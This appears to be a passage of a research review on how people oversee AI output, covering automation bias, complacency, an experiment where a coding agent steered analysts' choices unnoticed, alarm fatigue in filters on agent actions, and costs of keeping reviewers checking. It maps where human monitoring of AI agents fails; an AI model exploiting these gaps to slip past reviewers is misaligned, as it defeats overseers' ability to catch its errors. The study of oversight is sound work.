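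To estimate how many mistakes came from faulty updating, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical rule that predicted whether each statement was true from the AI's probability and the participant's final probability. The rule was right 75.3% of the time. Participants across both stages had the same information and were right 73.3% of the time. The difference accounts for 7.7% of their mistakes, which must therefore have come from faulty updating rather than lack of information. The true share could be higher, because a participant may know things that her final probability doesn't capture. Still, the rule would also have failed on most of the statements that participants got wrong.

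### Overconfidence or distrust

People might use the AI too little because they underestimate its accuracy or because they overestimate the accuracy of their own knowledge. Both errors lead to the same behaviour, but only the first is distrust of the AI.

There were signs of the second. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, while 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

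To separate the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues used second-stage statements that participants had judged without seeing the AI's assessment. From these judgments, they measured how much people's own information was worth for a given amount of effort. They could then estimate how people combined that information with the AI's probability when they had both.

A simple version of the estimate uses log odds. The log odds, or logit, of a probability is the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

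$$\text{logit(final)} = \text{constant} + w_{\text{own}} \times \text{logit(own)} + w_{\text{AI}} \times \text{logit(AI)}$$

If the two sources of information are independent, which was roughly true here, the correct value of each weight is 1. Participants put a weight of about 2.3 on their own information and 0.8 on the AI's. (The footnote that reports these numbers attaches them the other way round, but the paper's text and graphs fit only this reading.)

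Suppose a participant's own knowledge suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's estimate is 80%. If true and false statements are equally common and we ignore the constant, she should conclude that the statement is 63% likely to be true. With the weights that participants actually used, she ends up at 30%, the same probability her own knowledge suggested, and calls the statement false. She adjusts a reasonable amount in response to the AI, but she started by treating a weak hunch as strong evidence.

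Using a more flexible version of the same method, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's view of the AI would have raised their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, which assumes that all participants combined information in the same way. But the two estimates are so far apart that overconfidence was probably the main cause.

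This counts against the idea that people discount advice out of vigilance. These participants took the AI about as seriously as its record deserved, but gave it too little influence because they overrated themselves. Such overconfidence doesn't protect people against a bad source, and neither warnings nor reassurance about the AI would fix it. Feedback on reviewers' own mistakes may not help much either. Participants received this feedback after every statement, and Agarwal and colleagues found that learning during the experiment had little effect on accuracy.

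The same feedback showed participants the AI's mistakes, which on Dietvorst's account should have made them less willing to rely on it. There was little sign of this, possibly because the AI gave its confidence as a probability. Three in ten statements that an AI rates 70% likely to be true should turn out false, so one false statement is not a clear failure, unlike a prediction that an applicant will finish in the 80th percentile when he finishes in the 40th.

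Agarwal had reached a different conclusion in an earlier experiment with Moehring and others. The participants, who were professional radiologists, also made too little use of an AI's predictions, but the researchers attributed this to under-confidence in the AI and did not find that the radiologists were overconfident. The 2025 paper suggests that professionals may know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. That would fit Logg's finding about professional forecasters. However, the two experiments also differed in their subject matter and in how the researchers estimated people's own information, so expertise may not explain the different results.

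### Less checking and too little updating

The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those where it was undecided. Some of this could be because the AI tends to be confident about easy statements. But the second stage compared people who saw the AI's assessment with people who didn't, and seeing it reduced time spent, use of outside sources and clicks on the search link by 9% to 11% each. On statements the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, participants were 11 percentage points less likely to use an outside source.

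So the same people, during the same task, showed both the reduced checking that human factors researchers warn about and the overconfidence in their own opinions that advice researchers report. The two can occur together because how much evidence a reviewer gathers is separate from how much weight she gives her own opinion.

In this case, the reduction in checking did little harm. When the AI rated a statement as probably false, seeing that rating lowered by about 2.7 percentage points the chance that people's own information would have led them to the right answer. Across all statements, the effect was close to zero. A small loss like this might matter more for an overseer whose main job is to find rare errors, because the AI often makes those errors with high confidence.

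Agarwal and colleagues also used the second stage to compare ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |

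Both mixed arrangements did better than the AI alone, so people did contribute something. Their contribution came on the statements where the AI was unsure, and seeing the AI's assessment of those statements barely helped them. When people had the final say on every statement, the result was worse than the AI alone.

An employer who cared only about accuracy would therefore remove people from cases where the AI is confident. This works only if the AI's confidence is trustworthy, which Agarwal and colleagues ensured by checking it against tens of thousands of known answers. A developer who employs reviewers because she doesn't know when to trust the AI can't do the same. The participants also saw only a number, without an explanation that might have persuaded them.

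### What people say about AI and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust an AI. They can compare those answers with behaviour by running experiments that change only the stated source of a piece of advice. Any difference in how people use the advice must then come from what they believe about its source.

In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and other colleagues showed 265 physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses, including radiologists', less accurate whichever label it carried.

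Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a larger test with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an AI system had. They then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

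The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected a little under half of the error on average if they thought an AI had made it, and a little over half if they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers left 0.30 points more of the error uncorrected under the AI label, which is 22% more than under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the difference is 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a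 real effect in either direction.

The teachers' low opinion of the AI did not make them better at correcting its unfairly low marks. They rated it well below the human grader, by around 2 points on an 11-point scale for several qualities in the lenient case. Asked about AI grading in general, they were on average slightly unwilling to allow it and considered it slightly unethical. Many of those who explained their reservations said that an AI can't take account of a student's illness or home life, which fits the finding that people want a human to decide when individual circumstances matter.

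Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred because a harsh AI seemed competent, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the human grader's ability higher in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are too uncertain to conclude much from.

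Anyone could find the errors in the experiment by counting the correct answers on the list. This helps to isolate the effect of the label, but it makes the results weak evidence about errors that take skill to notice. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and the grade affected no student. Still, the experiment shows that the same reviewers can defer to an AI more than to a person on one kind of error but not on another. A developer who tested reviewers only with answers that were too generous would have missed the extra deference to the AI.

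The content of advice can also matter more than its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuoc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make the kind of decision public officials make, and gave them a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In one study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, to a similar extent for both sources. The researchers call this selective adherence. It is a form of checking a message against existing beliefs, and here it made decisions less fair.

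### When experts don't notice the influence

The teachers and physicians knew they had received advice, but an AI agent's influence can be harder to see because the agent makes suggestions while doing the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this influence with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for a realistic statistical analysis, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own research. They had to decide how to analyse the data and then recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

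The experiment focused on four choices about the analysis and on the final recommendation. Each of these five decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know that the coin flip had decided the agent's view.

On the four choices about the analysis, participants picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's stance on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the coin flips that set the agent's options on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through those earlier choices.

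Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

Experts can be unaware of other influences in the same way. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

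Neither option was wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure over-reliance. Analysts with no strong view could accept a reasonable suggestion without losing accuracy, and they may have found the agent's arguments convincing. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people defer to an AI more than to a capable colleague. It does show how readily people follow an AI when nothing they know contradicts its advice. The fact-checkers, by contrast, had their own information about each statement and had money at stake.

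However, even when analysts had already taken a side, an agent arguing for the other side raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points. The fact-checkers saw a number they could compare with their own hunch, while the analysts heard an argument from the same agent that was doing their analysis.

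## The case for deference from research on automation

The analysts who worked with Claude Code still had their own work to do, but many overseers only watch a system that is usually right and wait for it to go wrong. Human factors researchers have spent decades studying how badly people do this. Their case for deference is based on what happens to attention, skill and checking once a machine does most of the work, and it doesn't depend on people having a high opinion of machines.

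### The job that automation leaves to people

Engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that the operators must then do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Her examples come mainly from industrial plants, where operators monitor the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail.

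People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as an engineer can click "approve" without noticing what the AI has advised.

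Taking over is hard because skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may no longer be good at running it, and he will probably have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Radiologists who learned to read scans before AI tools drafted their reports are in much the same position as those first operators.

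People also struggle to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do. A company may install a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, and then ask a person to judge the computer's decisions. That person can't follow the calculations as the computer makes them, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Researchers who work on scalable oversight are trying to make the task possible by developing methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

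Bainbridge offers arguments and examples rather than new data, and one of her examples shows that people who can do a job themselves don't always defer to the machine. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### Missed failures under steady automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided what they describe as the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

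For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures. Some of them had a consistently poor routine, so it seems that people stop looking when a system is predictable, even if it isn't especially good.

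When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A rater who only rates may still be prone to automation bias, though. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in single medical tasks too, such as looking for cancer in scans and interpreting heart traces with a computer's help. These tasks require more judgement than noticing a malfunction on a display, which may be why doing only one task didn't protect people.

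The benefit of changing reliability suggests that employers could keep reviewers alert by planting errors in an AI's output. Bainbridge had already warned that operators in industrial plants would stop trusting a computer if engineers deliberately made it fail more often.

### Errors of omission and commission

A person using an automated aid makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both errors that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

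Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

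| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | none given |
| Total correct responses (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid failed to announce six events. Students using it missed 41% of these events, while students without it hardly ever missed them. Students using the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed every one.

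Yet the aid made people more accurate overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because the researchers scored the 12 failures more leniently than the other events. Anyone who looked only at total scores would have recommended the aid without realising that its users caught fewer than half of its mistakes.

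These students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Like the Greek teachers who thought poorly of AI graders, they still followed the machine when it was wrong. This counts against the vigilance position, especially since the gauges and map were perfectly reliable and in plain view. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

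In a second experiment, Skitka tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, with the second person helping to monitor. Some learned during training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these remedies reliably reduced either kind of error.

Students who were taught about the two errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. On this evidence, the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for might prevent about a third of errors of commission without reducing errors of omission.

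Telling people why an aid makes mistakes can backfire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which such an explanation made people trust an aid more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Professionals have also followed bad automated advice, though they might be less careless than students earning course credit. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist told airline pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

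### Why attention drifts, even among experts

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real error rate calls for. Researchers had usually treated it separately from automation bias until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model centered on attention.

On this account, a person with several tasks has to divide her attention between them. Checking the automated task takes attention away from the others, and she usually finds nothing wrong, so she checks less often. She then sees fewer of the system's failures, which gives her even less reason to check.

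The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. This makes sense if the problem is attention, because expertise helps a person interpret evidence only once she has looked at it, and after years with a reliable system she has learned that looking is seldom worthwhile. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In another, wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it.

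An instruction to check everything fails for a similar reason. It doesn't give the overseer more attention or help her decide which of several hundred outputs deserves it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias tends to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action, rather than helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case. An AI agent that asks for permission to run a command may have both faults. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, saw a calibrated probability for every statement, which may be one reason they still relied heavily on their own judgement.

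Parasuraman and Manzey also blame too much trust in the system. This makes the behavior of Skitka's students hard to explain, since they thought the aid was worse than it was. People may say they distrust a machine and still trust it when they are busy, but then we can't learn much about what they will do by asking them about trust.

### Not looking and not believing

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows a machine's bad advice without having seen the evidence against it. They call it strong automation bias when the person has seen that evidence but believed the machine instead.

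Skitka ran three more studies to find out which of these explained her students' errors of commission. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They learned how often each source was right, then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Studies involving a car and a nuclear reactor found no general preference for the computer either. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

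The reactor study also suggests that some of those errors may have come from a preference for action rather than deference to the machine. Students tended to follow whichever source recommended an emergency shutdown, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid recommended action, while the gauges usually implied that people should do nothing.

There is also medical evidence for weak automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The researchers thought students made the errors of commission partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

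The best evidence for strong automation bias comes from people who had already reached their own conclusion. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's help. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times, or in 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. Time pressure made these bad reversals more damaging but not more common.

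These reversals don't necessarily show a bias, because a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate may have good reason to adopt the AI's. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what a system's performance warrants, however confident the person was. This reply is incomplete, because even a sensible policy of deferring will sometimes produce a wrong answer. But deferring hurt these experts more often than it helped them, which suggests that they were deferring in the wrong cases.

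The results of a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues are harder to explain without deference. Participants studied another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

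Even so, weak automation bias is probably the greater threat to oversight. A reviewer is useful when she notices the AI's mistakes, and she can't do that if she never looks at the evidence. Her employer will also struggle to detect the problem, because an approval looks the same whether or not she checked. With strong automation bias, she catches a mistake but defers to the AI anyway, and an employer who records her first judgement can at least find out how often this happens. The strong form will matter more as AI systems improve, because reviewers will have better reasons to doubt themselves when they disagree with the AI.

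### Nurses with good and bad predictions

An experiment at Ohio State University suggests that showing people the evidence doesn't always stop them from deferring to AI. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patient cases. For each patient, they saw vital signs, laboratory results and other information, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The best ratings were high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the rest.

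Participants saw some cases without AI help. For others, they saw the AI's prediction of how likely an emergency was, its notes marking the relevant data, or both. The researchers, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, deliberately included cases on which the AI performed well, moderately or badly.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the researchers' own account of the results. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

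A decline of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, a nurse's concern is on average 3 points higher for emergency patients than for others. With the best AI predictions, that gap would grow to between 4.6 and 5 points. With the worst, it would shrink to almost nothing or reverse, so that she worried slightly more about non-emergency patients.

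Misleading predictions therefore did nearly twice as much harm as correct ones did good. An AI that made only these two kinds of prediction would still help on average, as Skitka's aid did, if fewer than about a third of them were misleading. But the nurses did not compensate for the AI's weaknesses. It struggled with some cases that they handled easily on their own, and its predictions led them to get those cases wrong.

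The notes on the data made no significant difference when a prediction was also present. The prediction was displayed as a solid red bar, and Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data didn't support the prediction. This is evidence against the idea that people discount a bad conclusion when they can see that the reasons for it are bad.

The nurses' results also don't fit neatly with Skitka's finding that people choose sensibly when the contrary evidence is equally visible. Her students read two clear recommendations and were told how reliable each source was. The nurses had to interpret vital signs themselves, and the AI's prediction may have influenced how they did so. Morey, Rayo and Woods similarly think that the AI changed how participants assessed patients, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer to it explains the results.

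Each participant saw only ten cases, which left little time to become bored or to learn to trust the AI from a long run of correct predictions. Deference can evidently happen without either. However, most participants were undergraduates, and it is easier to make a mistake when rating concern for a patient in a past case than when deciding to leave a real patient's bedside.

### When is it a mistake to stop checking?

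A person can miss a failure even if they monitor the system as often as they should. If failures are rare and checking takes time away from other work, the best policy may be to check only occasionally, which means missing failures that occur between checks. To prove complacency, researchers need to measure how often people check and compare this with the optimal rate, which depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does and what else the person could be doing. Parasuraman and colleagues' detection scores and Skitka's error counts don't show whether people checked less often than was optimal.

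Two of Skitka's findings do suggest that her students checked too little. If they had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have followed the target better than students without the aid, but there was no significant difference. And checking a wrong instruction would have taken only a glance, since the instruction identified which gauge or part of the map to look at. Missing unannounced events is easier to excuse, because catching them would have meant watching everything all the time.

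People also fail to get the full benefit of a reliable aid. A student who always obeyed Skitka's aid without looking at the gauges would have responded correctly to 88 events out of 100. Students who had both the aid and the gauges averaged 88.7. Students without the aid responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events on which it failed, so students who combined the aid and the gauges well could have scored close to 100. Students with the aid also got about five of the other 88 events wrong, even though it had told them what to do.

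Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. This result does not fit a simple account in which people defer to the machine.

People may also follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with attention or trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that software could predict how offenders would behave, but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A reviewer whose employer will blame her for overruling the AI, but not for agreeing with it, has the same reason to defer.

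### False alarms

People learn to ignore some automated systems. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm to miss as few problems as possible without considering how rare the problem is.

Suppose one in a thousand of an AI agent's actions is harmful, and an automated filter flags 99% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the filter will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 4,995. An engineer who reviews the flagged actions will see about 50 false alarms for every real one. She will learn to expect, usually correctly, that a flagged action is harmless.

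Nurses already face this problem with software that warns them about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* explains that nurses eventually tire of the warnings, which interrupt their work for many patients who clearly aren't at risk.

When the engineer ignores the filter's alarm, she overrides the filter but approves the action the agent proposed. Distrust of one automated system can therefore lead a person to let another act unchecked. To tell whether the engineer approves actions because she trusts the agent or because she is tired of the filter's alarms, her employer would have to vary how often each system is wrong.

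### What to expect from a reviewer of a mostly correct AI

If the deference position is correct, a reviewer will catch the smallest share of errors when the AI is consistently right and she has other work to do. That share should start to fall within the first half-hour. She will do worst on problems that the AI doesn't mention, because nothing prompts her to look. Experience, a second reviewer and a reminder to verify will help less than her employer expects.

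The research on automation also predicts that warning a reviewer in general terms that the AI is unreliable will do little, because the warning doesn't make her look at the evidence. The vigilance position predicts that it will make her reject more of the outputs she already finds doubtful. Both predictions could be right for different outputs. Some errors conflict with what she already knows, and she may notice those without looking for them. Others become apparent only when she opens the file or reads the source, and for these the research on automation gives the better prediction.

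As an AI gets more accurate, its reviewer may contribute less even though the results improve. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% because she has stopped expecting mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs, 7 errors now get past her instead of 40, but she catches only 3 instead of 60. This is good for an employer who wants accurate work, but bad for a developer who relies on her to stop an agent from doing something disastrous, because she is now half as likely to notice if the agent tries.

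## The view that checking depends on its costs and benefits

People might stop checking a reliable machine because their attention is limited, or because checking is seldom worth the effort. If the second explanation is right, people check an AI's output when they expect to gain by it and accept it otherwise, so they are neither vigilant nor deferential by nature.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, though people may weigh the options subconsciously. Going along with the AI takes almost no effort, so people tend to do it unless checking is easy or the stakes are high. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

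A simple rule captures the idea. A reviewer should check an output when

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an error that gets through takes her 100 minutes to repair, while a check takes 6 minutes and reveals half of all errors. Checking is worthwhile if she thinks more than 12% of outputs are wrong, because 0.12 × 0.5 × 100 = 6. The table shows what happens over 1,000 outputs if she knows the AI's error rate and follows this rule.

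| AI's error rate | Does she check? | Errors that get through | Her time spent on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100 | 16,000 minutes |
| 11% | No | 110 | 11,000 minutes |
| 5% | No | 50 | 5,000 minutes |

Each improvement in the AI saves her time. But when the error rate falls from 20% to 11%, she stops checking and ten more errors get through. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model with a similar result, in which people pay less attention as an AI improves, so a person and a better algorithm together can do worse than a person and a weaker one.

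The reviewer often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose each error that gets through also loses other people 1,000 minutes. With the AI that is wrong 5% of the time, checking everything would take her 6,000 minutes and save her only 2,500, so she doesn't do it, even though it would save everyone else 25,000 minutes. If she counted their losses as her own, she would check whenever she thought more than about 1.1% of outputs were wrong.

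The rule depends on the error rate the reviewer perceives, which may differ from the real one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect how much effort they put in, and so help determine whether a better AI leads to better results. A reviewer who has stopped checking also won't find out if an update makes the AI worse. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the rule implies, because she learns from it whether to check more.

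### Cheaper checks and higher pay

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test how the effort of checking affects whether people do it. Crowdworkers had to find the real exit among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

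People who saw only the AI's suggestion over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much easier than finding the way out. Giving the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") made no detectable difference, presumably because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze.

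In another experiment, 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They over-relied less when the bonus was higher, but the estimated effect of highlighting the route was more than twice that of raising the bonus. An employer might therefore reduce over-reliance more by making checks easier than by paying more for accuracy. That depends on finding a format that makes errors easy to see, which is harder for an explanation of a tax rule than for a route through a maze.

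Another weakness of paying for accuracy is that a person who copies a correct AI earns as much as one who thinks the problem through. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing the incentives can reduce over-reliance. One of its schemes varies the bonus with the AI's confidence, which is used to estimate how valuable a person's own effort is on that item. This scheme requires the AI's confidence to be well calibrated.

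Accountability, like pay, can give a reviewer more to lose from missing an error. Skitka and her colleagues found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But if a reviewer's manager counts how many outputs she processes, she has more to lose by spending 6 minutes on a check.

The rule also implies that people will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. But they look at every image, so the rule can explain these misses only if it also applies to how long they look.

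### Why reliable AI is expensive to oversee

An employer could try to keep reviewers checking by paying them enough to make it worth their while. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled why this gets harder as AI improves. In their model, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply when errors are rare. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the result.

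Suppose a reviewer bears none of the loss from errors. Her employer can't see whether she has checked an output, so he pays her a bonus whenever an output turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and a check reveals an error with probability *d*, checking raises the chance that the output is right by *p* × *d*. She will therefore check only if the bonus is at least *C* / (*p* × *d*), where *C* is her pay for the time a check takes. For a 6-minute check that reveals half of errors, the bonus has to be worth 60 minutes' pay when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 240 minutes' pay when it is wrong 5% of the time.

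The employer has to pay this bonus on almost every output, including all those that would have been right anyway. He pays an average of 54 minutes' pay per output with the less accurate AI and 234 with the more accurate one, for 6 minutes of work. If each error costs him 1,000 minutes' pay, a check is worth 100 minutes' pay to him in the first case and 25 in the second. He will therefore pay for checks on the less accurate AI but not on the more accurate one, even though a check on either is worth far more than the time it takes.

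According to Wharton, an employer in this position may delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton suggests that it helps if people can predict which tasks the AI is weak at. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and all its errors fall in a recognisable fifth of its outputs. A quarter of those outputs are then wrong, well above the 12% threshold in the first example, so the reviewer would check them. Checking those 200 outputs would catch 25 of the 50 errors in 1,200 minutes, whereas checking all 1,000 would take 6,000 minutes to catch the same number.

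The employer could also pay only for errors that the reviewer catches. A bonus of 240 minutes' pay for each one would cost him an average of 6 minutes' pay per output, because she would rarely earn it. But he would have to know which of her objections are correct, or she could earn the bonus by objecting to everything.

He can know this if he plants the errors himself. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss them. Planted errors also raise the error rate that reviewers encounter. Adding 80 of them to 1,000 outputs that already contain 50 errors would raise the rate to just over 12%. That is enough for the reviewer in the first example to check everything, as long as missing a planted error is as bad for her as missing a real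 one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to evaluate workers' performance. If the contracting argument is right, though, the monitoring may not work unless reviewers have something to gain or lose by it.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands decides many times a day whether to check them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that people aren't checking, since most of the commands are probably safe.

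Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This fits this view, because plans are written to be read and a bad plan wastes the user's time. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

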